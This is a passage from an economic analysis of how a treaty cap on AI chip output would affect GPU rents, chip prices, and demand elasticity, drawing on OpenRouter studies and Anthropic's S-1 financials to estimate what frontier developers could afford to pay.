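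Buyers in the last shortage seem to have reasoned this way. H100 rents peaked near $8 an hour in early 2024, a few months after used H100s peaked at a little over $40,000, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). Under the assumptions above, five years at $8 would have made an H100 worth about $193,000. Few large customers paid the peak rate, which explains some of the gap, but buyers must also have expected the shortage to end soon, and it did. Barkr is puzzled that its index of resale prices reached a record in March 2026 although H100 rents were 60 to 70 percent below their peak, and suggests that owners value control of their own hardware. A simpler explanation may be that chip prices had never included several years of $8 rents, so they did not have to fall much when rents did.

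Current prices suggest that buyers expect rents to fall when nothing limits supply. If April's negotiated rent of $3.82 an hour held for five years, a B200 would be worth about $81,000. IntuitionLabs, which compiles price guides, puts an eight-chip B200 server at $400,000 to $500,000, or about $56,000 a chip. A 16 percent annual fall in rents would explain the difference. Buyers also pay for networking equipment, so the fall they expect is probably somewhat smaller.

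How long buyers expect the cap to last affects the price of long contracts as well as chips. Suppose the rent is $3 today and would fall 16 percent a year without a cap. Ignoring discounting, a fair price for a five-year contract is then the average rent over the five years, about $2.18. If a cap doubled the rent to $6 and kept it there, the five-year price would rise to $6, or 2.75 times its old level, while the spot price would only double. If buyers expected the cap to last only one year, the five-year price would rise by 28 percent. In an ordinary shortage spot prices move first, but with a credible treaty, chip prices and long contracts could jump first, on the day governments announced it and before chips were in short supply.

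### Used chips and how long they last

Under an output cap, buyers who could not get new chips would turn to used ones. The 2026 shortage has already raised the value of used chips. MPAK (2026), in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin*, reported figures from the data company Silicon Data showing used B200s at 158 percent of their launch price about a year after they went on sale. The H100 had lost less than half its launch price in four years, and the A100 still sold for about a quarter of its original price. Straight-line depreciation over five years would have valued the H100 at 20 percent of its launch price and the A100 at zero.

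Dollar prices for used chips are less certain. Barkr values a used H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 and an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000. But Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes a retired cluster with 9,600 A100s whose asking price comes to at most $6,250 per A100, even with the whole price attributed to those chips. IntuitionLabs warns that most published figures for used chips are asking prices, which can differ from what buyers pay. Some of the companies that publish these figures also have a stake in the market. Barkr sells valuations to lenders, and Silicon Data's founder runs Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that buyers there have asked for quantities ranging from hundreds to tens of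 thousands of chips.

Estimates of how long a chip stays useful range from four to eight years. Barkr notes that Microsoft and Google spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon went back from six years to five for some servers. Microsoft rented out V100s, the generation before the A100, for about seven and a half years.

Nvidia benefits from long estimates of chip life, because a chip that lasts is better security for a loan. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put the chips' working life at seven to eight years, while most lenders assume four, according to *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* (Blake, 2026). In some deals Nvidia guarantees up to 25 percent of what the chips will be worth at the end. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (Reuters, 2026) found that banks and investors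 have valued the chips less generously.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* is sceptical of the longer estimates of chip lifespan. It argued that strong demand for old chips would show in their rents, but in December 2025 an H100 rented for only about $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. Rents have risen since, so that evidence is out of date. By the same argument, the rise points to stronger demand for old chips, which became valuable again when new ones were scarce. A cap would prolong that scarcity and make the longer estimates more realistic.

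Even under scarcity, hardware failures would limit how much a chip is worth. Data-centre GPUs fail at roughly 9 percent a year, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026), which takes the figure from Meta's account of training Llama 3. If none of the failed chips could be repaired, a chip earning $9 an hour would be worth about $171,000 instead of $220,000 over a five-year life, and about $214,000 instead of $303,000 over an eight-year life. Technicians can repair some failed chips, and high rents would make more repairs worthwhile, so the actual value for each lifespan probably lies between the two figures.

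### Whether chipmakers would charge the full price

The formula gives the most a buyer would pay for a chip, which may be far more than the manufacturer charges. If a chip is worth $220,000 and Nvidia sells it for $50,000, the buyer gains $170,000. Rents are the same whether Nvidia charges $50,000 or $220,000, because the stock of chips is the same.

Nvidia appears to have charged less in 2026 than buyers would have paid. It reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October. The margin was 73.4 percent a year earlier, when revenue was half as large, and 74.6 percent a year before that. Raising all prices by 50 percent over the past year, with costs unchanged, would have lifted the margin from 73.4 to about 82 percent.

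Nvidia's prices can rise even when its margin is steady. If more expensive memory raises the cost of a chip by 20 percent, Nvidia has to raise its price by 20 percent to keep the same margin. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said on a November 2025 call transcribed by Motley Fool (2025) that costs were rising and the company was working to keep margins in the mid-seventies. For the quarter that ends in January 2027, Nvidia expects a margin of only 71 to 72 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia has passed on higher costs but added little extra for scarcity.

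Many buyers waited instead. In early 2026, new Blackwell systems had delivery dates in June or July. Other companies took some of the profit that Nvidia could have made by charging more. SemiAnalysis found that server manufacturers had raised their prices by far more than their component costs had risen. Anyone who sold a used B200 for 58 percent above its launch price also took some of that profit.

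Nvidia would have less reason to hold prices down under a cap. It can now raise its profits by selling more chips. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November the company raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year to January 2028 from 70 percent to 75 percent. If a cap froze the number of chips it could sell, almost all of that growth would have to come from higher prices. High prices also encourage customers to design their own chips, but under a global cap those chips would need quota too. Huang resigned in November and Kress is interim chief executive, so the people who held prices down may not be the ones who set them under a cap.

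China gives some evidence of what chips cost when dealers set the price. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that dealers there were asking up to $3.4 million in November 2026 for servers with Nvidia's B300, which American export rules bar from China. That was five to six times the American price. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Buyers were also adapting graphics cards made for games. A global cap would not necessarily produce the same multiples, because these prices include a premium for legal risk and supply in the rest of the world was still growing. But they do show that some buyers will pay several times the official price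 when they have no other way to get chips.

If Nvidia kept its prices low and rationed its chips, its choice of customers would affect rents in the open market. Every chip it sold to a hyperscaler for internal use, instead of to a specialist cloud, would leave one fewer for renters, and spot prices would rise more than the overall shortfall alone would cause.

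## How much buyers cut back when computing power costs more

Under the price rule, the elasticity ε matters as much as the size of the shortfall. A freeze on output would put the stock about 40 percent below baseline after one year. Rents would then rise 3.6-fold if ε is 0.4, but only 1.5-fold if it is 1.2.

Good estimates for accelerators are hard to find. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, looked for a price elasticity of demand for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that accelerators mostly perform, and found none. They used three studies of rented cloud computers instead. The oldest estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013. A recent one found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of machines, with only one category of large customer slightly above 1. Another found about 0.5 where customers could choose between spot and on-demand capacity.

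Those customers were renting virtual machines, probably mostly to run ordinary software. Many could also have moved to another cloud or bought their own servers when prices rose. Under a global cap on accelerators, buyers as a group would have no other source, so these figures are more likely to overstate ε than understate it.

### Token prices on OpenRouter

Most of the evidence about AI itself comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account and pay by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices and token counts collected from OpenRouter's public website. It studies open-source models, which anyone may download and run, because several companies host the same model at different prices. Each of its 32,539 observations covers one host's traffic for one model on one day.

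Researchers estimated how the number of tokens a host served each day varied with its price, adjusting for the date and for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the longest text it accepts. They found an elasticity of 0.55, meaning that a 1% higher price went with about 0.55% fewer tokens. That figure is too low, because better models both cost more and attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. When they also adjusted for which model the host was serving, the elasticity rose to 1.08.

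A cheap host may be better in ways the data do not record, such as reliability. The preferred estimate therefore also adjusts for each host's usual popularity with each model, and for anything that affected a model's use on a particular day. The resulting estimate, 1.11, measures the effect of a host changing its price relative to others serving the same model.

Even if 1.11 is correct for a single host, it is too high for the whole market. Suppose ten hosts each serve 100 units of the same model, and one raises its price by 10 percent. It loses 11 units, an elasticity of 1.1, but 9 of them go to other hosts and only 2 are no longer bought. If all ten hosts raised their prices by 10 percent, customers would gain nothing by switching, and each host would lose only the 2 units, an elasticity of 0.2. The split between 9 and 2 is invented, but Demirer and colleagues agree that the market-wide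 figure must be substantially smaller than theirs. Some of the response they measured also came from OpenRouter's software, which picks a host, partly by price, for customers who do not choose one.

The 1.11 estimate has not held up well. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) repeated the three comparisons on about 53,000 observations from OpenRouter's own records, which they obtained under licence and which cover January 2024 to April 2026.

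**Elasticity of a host's token sales to its posted price**

| Held constant | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Model on each date, and host of each model | 1.11 | −0.28 |

The negative figure would mean that hosts sold more when they charged more, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error allows an elasticity of up to about 0.4, well below 1.11. The true elasticity could be higher than 0.4, because hosts may raise prices when they are busy, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Together, the two results leave customers' response to a single host's price very uncertain.

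OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), gives a much lower elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, meaning that across models, a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This estimate has the same flaw as the 0.55, since it compares good, expensive models with weaker, cheaper ones. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 15 cents, yet customers used them in similar amounts. Many of those customers evidently thought Claude was worth the extra money, but that does not show what they would do if both prices doubled.

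### Tokens per request

Users can also respond to higher prices by sending shorter prompts or asking an AI agent to take fewer steps. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tried to measure this response from the number of tokens in an average request. They needed price changes that were not caused by changes in demand. One possible source was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released two very cheap models around January 2025, which should have pushed expensive rivals to cut prices.

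They found from that episode that a 1 percent higher price was associated with 0.12 percent fewer tokens per request. The estimate became 0.11 percent fewer when they added a measure of recent rival models' capability. When they used all four of their measures, a 1 percent higher price was associated with 0.19 percent *more* tokens, but a statistical test showed that the four measures were inconsistent with each other.

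The DeepSeek episode was a weak test because rivals' posted prices hardly moved. Zhang and colleagues got similar results from almost any other eight-week period when they made related estimates of how price affects a model's market share. Their method mostly compared expensive models with cheap ones. Customers send their longest and hardest jobs to the most capable models, which also tend to cost more, so tokens per request can rise with price even if every customer economises. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they could not establish whether higher prices raise or lower tokens per request, and they set the response to zero in the rest of their analysis.

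Their estimates of how customers switch between models are firmer, but switching models is not the same as using less computing power. A 1 percent higher price lowered a model's share of tokens by about 0.7 percent in comparisons across models, and by about 0.9 percent when they tracked changes in a model's own price. Sellers' profit margins would imply a drop of 1.4 to 1.9 percent. Most of the lost customers go to another model, which also runs on accelerators.

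Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe its customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use chatbots directly mostly don't use OpenRouter, and both groups probably respond more slowly to price changes.

### Figures that researchers assumed

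Some published elasticities are assumptions in a model. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) added AI computing to a long-range model of energy use and ran it for the United States with elasticities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. They took the range from 0.2 to 0.7 from research on internet services and Bitcoin adoption, and 1.2 lies outside it. Electricity demand differed by no more than 5 percent across the three runs, and they concluded that AI computing responds weakly to price. That result describes their model, in which income growth drives most of the demand. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a theoretical paper about cryptocurrency mining that doubles as AI inference, uses an elasticity above 1 as a mathematical condition and does not estimate one.

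*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks independent developers as the most price-sensitive buyers, followed by consumer chatbots, then business software, with self-driving vehicles, industrial robots and medical diagnosis last. It, too, gives no estimates. The order is plausible, and it matters under a cap because the most sensitive buyers would leave first. For example, if half of an initial 100 units of demand has an elasticity of 1.5 and half has 0.3, the average is 0.9. Doubling the price would shrink the sensitive half from 50 units to 18 and the other half from 50 to 41, which would lower the average elasticity to 0.66. Quadrupling the original price would lower it to 0.49. Each further cut in supply would therefore raise rental prices by more than the last, until the remaining buyers started to run out of money.

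### From AI services to chips

Most people who use AI never rent an accelerator. They buy a subscription or tokens, and the seller rents the chips. Economists call the seller's demand for chips a derived demand, and its elasticity follows from three other quantities:

ε = s·η + (1 − s)·σ

- s is the share of the cost of AI services that goes on computing power.
- η (eta) is the elasticity of demand for AI services, the percentage by which users cut back when those services cost 1 percent more.
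- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which sellers reduce their use of computing power relative to other inputs, such as engineers' time, when computing power becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to them.

Suppose s is 0.6, η is 1 and σ is 0.2, and rents rise 10 percent. The cost of providing AI services rises 6 percent. If sellers raise their prices by the same amount, users buy 6 percent less. Sellers also use 0.8 percent less computing power per unit of service, which is (1 − 0.6) × 0.2 × 10. Demand for GPU-hours therefore falls 6.8 percent, so ε is 0.68.

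The share s depends on which costs the price has to cover. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token pricing, attributes the cost of running a trained model to computing, memory bandwidth and energy. A buyer of GPU-hours gets all three together, so for a company that only hosts open-source models, s may be close to 1. The price of a leading closed model must also cover research, staff and sales. Zhang and colleagues, using Epoch AI's compilation of company statements and press reports, put OpenAI's spending on inference at $8.0 billion in 2025, and their figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion. Inference therefore took about 69 percent of revenue, or 39 percent counting only the $4.5 billion that served paying users. A value of 0.6 is reasonable, but anything from 0.4 to 0.8 could be right.

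Evidence on σ is scarce and mostly concerns research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. The estimates ranged from about 0.9 to 2.6 when computing power was treated as a simple quantity. They fell to around zero or below when it was measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which accounts for the growing size of the largest training runs. A negative value makes no economic sense here, so the plainest reading is that substitution was close to impossible. Some of these estimates rest on only 16 observations.

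Companies that serve users can save computing power, for example by caching, which stores text that a model has already processed so that it need not process it again. Borri and colleagues found that tokens read from a cache grew to between two-fifths and half of all tokens on OpenRouter. They link the falling price per token to caching and to sending requests to cheaper models, at a time when many companies were struggling with their AI bills.

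Users can also switch to a smaller model, which may let them buy as many tokens as before while using far less computing power. Studies that count tokens miss this saving. Users of frontier models still have room to switch, but much of the market already uses cheaper models. In the data of Demirer and colleagues, only a small fraction of tokens in December 2025 came from models near the frontier. Translation customers paid an average of 17 cents per million prompt tokens, compared with $1.40 for people writing text to rank well in search engines. A σ of 0.2 allows for some saving of both kinds, and 0.5 would be plausible once companies had redesigned their products.

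### How far higher rents raise token prices

The derived-demand rule assumes sellers pass on the whole increase in their costs. If they pass on only half, the first term, s·η, halves, and ε in the example falls from 0.68 to 0.38. If they pass on none, ε is only 0.08. A 20 percent shortfall would then raise rents sixteenfold. No seller could afford that at unchanged token prices, so sellers would have to ration customers or raise prices long before rents rose that far.

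The evidence on pass-through is indirect. Posted prices seldom change once a model is on sale. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5 percent of weeks for open-source models and 0.9 percent for closed models. Zhang and colleagues estimated the cost of running models of a given size from the prices of the cheapest independent hosts. These estimates helped explain why some models are more expensive than others, but not when a particular model's price changed.

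Their data run to October 2026, so they include that spring's rise in rental prices. From early 2024 to the end of the data, the average price of models already on sale, weighted by use, rose about 11 percent a year. This increase came from two heavily used models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose makers ended low introductory prices. That looks more like ordinary marketing than a general response to the cost of chips.

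Wide profit margins also cushion users against higher rents. Zhang and colleagues compared what developers charge for their models with what the cheapest independent host charges for the same model. The median gap was 73 percent, so where the developer charged $1, the cheapest host charged 27 cents. If computing power accounts for all 27 cents and rents double, the developer's costs rise by at most 27 cents. A developer that passes on only that increase raises its price by 27 percent, while a host with no margin has to double its price. Developers that keep the same percentage margin would also double their prices.

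Slow changes to posted prices would protect users only briefly, because customers replace models quickly. A leading model loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within 12 weeks and three-quarters within 20. If developers set the prices of new models to reflect higher rents, most spending could be at the new prices within about five months. Until then, sellers would probably rely on usage limits and slower service, as they did in 2026. Such rationing reduces chip use without any customer responding to a price, so rents could rise less than the low short-run elasticity implies, but some users would go without service they would have paid for.

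### Falling prices and soaring use

A common argument for a high elasticity is that AI has become much cheaper and people now use far more of it. This is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Efficiency gains that lower prices proportionally increase total chip use only if the elasticity is above 1. If a model needs half as many chips per token and the price per token also halves, total chip use rises only if users more than double the number of tokens they use.

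Cheaper tokens and rising use do not show that AI demand is elastic enough for a cap to have only a mild effect on rents, because demand would have grown even at constant prices. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew about 13,700-fold between February 2024 and October 2026, from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell 71 percent a year, which is about 27-fold over the same period. If the lower price caused all of the growth in traffic, the elasticity would be 2.9.

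The estimated elasticity would be 19 instead of 2.9 if price were measured as the average posted price of the tokens customers bought, which fell by only 17 percent a year because customers kept moving to better models. No plausible product has an elasticity of 19, and a method that gives such different results from the same growth in traffic is measuring something other than the response to price. Researchers also disagree about the price index. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price per token was roughly constant in 2025, while Borri and colleagues, who could see actual payments, found that it fell by about 30 percent.

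If the true elasticity were 1, a 27-fold fall in price would have increased use 27-fold, leaving another 500-fold increase to explain. Much of that increase came from new kinds of work. Agents' share of tokens rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026. The average coding agent request used 41,000 tokens in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. Lower prices probably encouraged some of this, but in early 2024 hardly anyone could have bought such work at any price.

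The 2026 rental market shows how misleading the method can be. Ornn's figures imply that customers rented about 37 percent more A100 capacity in September than in March, while the spot price rose 20 percent. Demand had grown faster than supply, but the method would imply that people use more computing power when it becomes more expensive.

*State of AI* finds "some evidence" of a Jevons paradox in the heavy use of the cheapest models, but it does not test for one, and its trend line across models is almost flat. Demirer and colleagues think their results are evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run, because an elasticity barely above 1 at the host level implies an elasticity below 1 for the whole market. They leave open whether years of falling prices have a larger effect, since companies take time to decide how much AI to use.

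### The first months and later years

Customers need time to react even when switching is easy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about 12 percent of a model's customers reconsider their choice in a given week. At that rate, about half of the eventual response to a price change appears within five weeks and nearly nine-tenths within sixteen. Changing models on OpenRouter can mean editing one line of code, but a company that wants to stop using AI for customer service has to hire people or drop the service, which takes much longer.

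The table applies the derived-demand rule to three situations. The values are judgements informed by the evidence above. This is especially true of the values for η, which no study has estimated precisely.

**Elasticity of demand for computing power used in AI services**

| Situation | s | η | σ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First few months | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| After about a year | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
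| After several years | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.06 |

The share s rises down the table because more expensive chips would make up a larger part of the cost of AI services. This makes demand more elastic, since a further 1 percent rise in rents then raises the price users pay by more.

Buyers could also become less sensitive to price over a longer period. Companies that have dismissed staff or rebuilt their software around AI will find it hard to give up. *AI Token Futures Market* predicts that the market's overall elasticity will fall as business software and robots account for more of demand. Buyers may also respond differently to rising prices than to falling ones, because a company that adopted AI when it was cheap would not necessarily drop it when it became expensive.

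### A range for ε

These estimates leave out research and training, which use as much computing power as inference at some companies. OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, slightly more than on inference. A developer with a fixed dollar budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, because doubling rents halves the hours it can buy. If it raises more money to keep up with its rivals, its elasticity is lower. If research accounts for half of demand, with an elasticity between 0.5 and 1, and inference has an elasticity of 0.68, the elasticity of the whole market is between about 0.6 and 0.85.

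For a cap that has lasted a year or more, a reasonable range for ε is 0.4 to 1.2, with 0.7 as the central value. The cloud studies run from about 0.5 to 1.2. An elasticity above 1.2 is hard to defend. Estimates that found a response to a single OpenRouter host's price put it at only about 1.1, even counting customers who switched hosts. With s at 0.6 and σ at 0.5, an elasticity above 1.2 would also require η to exceed 1.6. Values below 0.4 are harder to rule out. With s at 0.6 and σ at 0.2, they would require an η of about 0.5 or less, which could be right if most AI use proved essential to the companies that pay for it.

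An elasticity of 0.2 to 0.5 is more realistic for the first few months, because token prices and users' habits would have had little time to change. At 0.25, a stock 10 percent below baseline would raise rents by about half. At the central long-run value of 0.7, rents would rise that much only with a shortfall of about 25 percent, and the 40 percent shortfall from a one-year freeze would roughly double them.

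## How much frontier AI developers could pay

A tighter cap would make rents depend more on what the remaining bidders could afford. The best public evidence on a frontier developer's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before a planned stock-market listing and amended in November to add third-quarter results. Estimates based on revenue, cash and the wages that AI saves put the highest rent a developer could afford at between 1.3 and about 40 times today's.

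### What a GPU-hour earns

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it made a profit of about $2.54 billion, based on a margin of 15 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Subtracting that profit and the $9.86 billion cost of computing and infrastructure (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*) from revenue leaves about $4.6 billion for other costs, such as salaries and sales.

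Anthropic does not publish the number of GPU-hours it uses. If it paid an average of $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour, a little less than H100s rented for in October, its third-quarter bill covered 3.95 billion hours, or about 1.8 million H100-equivalents running continuously. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The table assumes the share was exactly a third in the third quarter.

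**Anthropic's revenue and costs per GPU-hour, third quarter of 2026**

| | All computing | Computing that serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $9.86 billion | $3.29 billion |
| GPU-hours at $2.50 | 3.95 billion | 1.32 billion |
| Revenue per GPU-hour | $4.30 | $12.89 |
| Other costs per GPU-hour | $1.15 | $3.46 |
| Highest affordable rent | $3.14 | $9.43 |

If Anthropic continued all its research, it could pay 26 percent more for computing before its adjusted profit disappeared. If it stopped research and kept only the chips that serve customers, it could pay 3.8 times as much. The assumed $2.50 affects the dollar amounts but not these ratios. Anthropic could not stop research for long, because customers soon move to newer models.

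The split of computing between research and serving customers is the least certain number in this calculation. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44 percent in the second quarter. That would put the cost of serving customers at $6.5 billion, more than the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing that quarter. PitchBook may have counted research as a cost of serving customers, or included large costs other than computing. If serving customers took half of Anthropic's computing instead of a third, the highest rent Anthropic could afford without research would be $6.29, 2.5 times today's.

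Revenue per dollar of computing can also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, when its revenue was $4.5 billion, or about $1.70 per dollar of inference. In the first half of 2026 that ratio was at least $5.50 per dollar, if Downing's split is right. The two figures come from different kinds of accounts, which may explain part of the jump.

OpenAI's finances were much weaker in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, based on audited accounts that Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. Zhang and colleagues used an estimate of about $8.0 billion for OpenAI's inference costs that year, which implies $1.63 of revenue per dollar spent on inference. Research computing cost another $8.3 billion, leaving about $17.7 billion of other costs, which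 alone exceeded revenue. Some of those other costs were probably stock-based pay, which uses no cash, but on these figures investors in effect paid for all of OpenAI's computing.

All these limits assume that token prices stay the same. Under a cap, every developer would face higher rents, and they could raise prices together. If customers' total spending stayed the same while the GPU-hours serving them halved, revenue per GPU-hour would double from $12.89 to $25.78. Anthropic could then pay about $18.90 per GPU-hour after its other costs, or 7.5 times today's rent.

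Developers did not manage this in 2026, even though computing power was scarce. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Competition was pushing token prices down while compute rents were rising. A global cap would limit rivals' capacity too, so it would probably weaken that competition, but this would take time.

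Anthropic has already paid a premium for extra capacity. It spent about $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72 between the second and third quarters. If the higher price of short-term capacity caused the whole fall, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, that capacity cost about 50 percent more than capacity under long contracts. This estimate is rough because price cuts and extra research would also have lowered revenue per dollar, while efficiency gains would have raised it.

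### Paying for research

Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and training, which bring in no revenue until a new model is on sale. Epoch AI estimates that research took $4.1 billion, or 60 percent of the total, in 2025, and its share has grown since. OpenAI's split was close to even that year. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example of a public disclosure, a developer spends 64 percent of its computing on making models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers, which is close to Downing's account of Anthropic.

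A developer with this much research computing can serve more customers by moving chips from research instead of renting more. If a third of its chips serve customers and two-thirds do research, moving half the research chips doubles the number of customers it can serve. It would therefore not pay $9.43 for another GPU-hour to serve customers while it was running experiments it valued at $4 per GPU-hour. The rent it would offer depends on the value of its least useful research, which no one outside the company can observe.

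A developer can spend on research only the money it has or can raise. Anthropic had about $146.6 billion available at the end of September in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to cover almost four years of computing at its third-quarter rate. Much of that money may already be committed. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion before 2031. If its revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, Anthropic would be about $20 billion short over the first year, and its reserves could cover that shortfall.

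If revenue grows enough to pay for those commitments and Anthropic spends half its reserves over two years on outbidding others, it would have another $9.2 billion a quarter to spend. Together with its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, that would let it pay 2.2 times its third-quarter bill for the same number of GPU-hours. If long contracts protected it from the new price on everything except its $5.0 billion of short-term computing, it could pay 3.3 times as much for that portion.

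Anthropic would also be exposed to higher rents under a cap, because SpaceX could end its contracts with the company at short notice. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029 under two agreements, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors calculates that these will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either company can end them on 90 days' notice after their initial periods end in January and March 2027. If a cap doubled rents, SpaceX could give notice and ask for a higher price, and a large part of Anthropic's computing would cost more within a few months.

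Anthropic could raise more money by selling shares. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in November, and selling 5 percent of the company at $1.5 trillion would raise $75 billion. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The companies that build the data centres do most of the borrowing, against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. How much Anthropic can bid for future capacity therefore depends partly on whether lenders believe it will pay.

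Lenders may be getting more cautious. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk runs SpaceX, which would benefit if competing providers could not borrow, and Lambda borrowed that same month. But about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments carry a right to cancel or depend on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance or permits.

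### Why rivals might bid more than computing earns

A developer may pay for computing partly to stop a competitor from getting ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI. If the company's leaders believe that, they will value research for helping them avoid that loss as well as for the revenue it might bring.

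Suppose two developers have an equal chance of winning a market worth $100 billion, and using a particular cluster would raise either one's chance to 60 percent. If the cluster would otherwise stand idle, it is worth $10 billion to each developer. If the rival would otherwise use it, a developer that fails to rent it has only a 40 percent chance, so the cluster is worth $20 billion. If both bid up to that amount, the developer that rents the cluster can expect $40 billion after rent, and its rival can expect the same. Each would have expected $50 billion if the cluster had never existed, and the $20 billion they lose between them goes to the cluster's owner.

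Bids based on rivalry would become more common under a cap, because a developer that lost a cluster could no longer order another and would have to take chips from someone else. A treaty that also limited training runs would remove much of the reason for such bids.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, but they would not need to bid against it for computing because they are also its suppliers. Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". To rent a TPU that Google could use for its own model, Gemini, Anthropic would have to offer more than Google expects to earn from that use, and Google might refuse to rent it out at any price.

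### What a GPU-hour saves in wages

Employers could afford to pay much more for AI than developers now charge if it saves enough of their workers' time. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so rents have a long way to rise before they reduce demand. An example with a coding agent shows what that claim requires. Assume that

- a programmer costs an employer $100 an hour, including taxes and benefits;
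- tokens cost $5 per million, about what SemiAnalysis paid in early 2026;
- an average request uses 118,000 tokens, as coding requests on OpenRouter did in October;
- each request saves the programmer three minutes, after time spent checking the result.

A request then costs 59 cents and saves $5 of the programmer's time, or 8.5 times its cost. Anthropic's estimated revenue of $12.89 per GPU-hour implies that each GPU-hour serves about 22 requests, which save programmers about 66 minutes, worth $109. After its other costs, Anthropic could pay about $106 per GPU-hour in rent, 42 times today's rate.

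The result depends heavily on the assumption that each request saves three minutes. If each request saves one minute, the return is 2.8 times the cost and the highest rent is about $33. If it saves 20 seconds, the request costs more than the saved time is worth. A return of five to ten times the cost requires a saving of about 1.8 to 3.5 minutes per request, which is plausible for a skilled user with suitable work.

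SemiAnalysis based its figure on its own experience, including a week in which it used billions of tokens for programming, data collection and financial models. It did not publish a measurement of time saved, and it acknowledged that its contacts are unusually committed to AI. The firm also benefits when customers expect scarcity, because it helps arrange GPU rentals and sells data on their prices. Its figure is a reasonable guess for enthusiastic users, but there is little reason to apply it to everyone.

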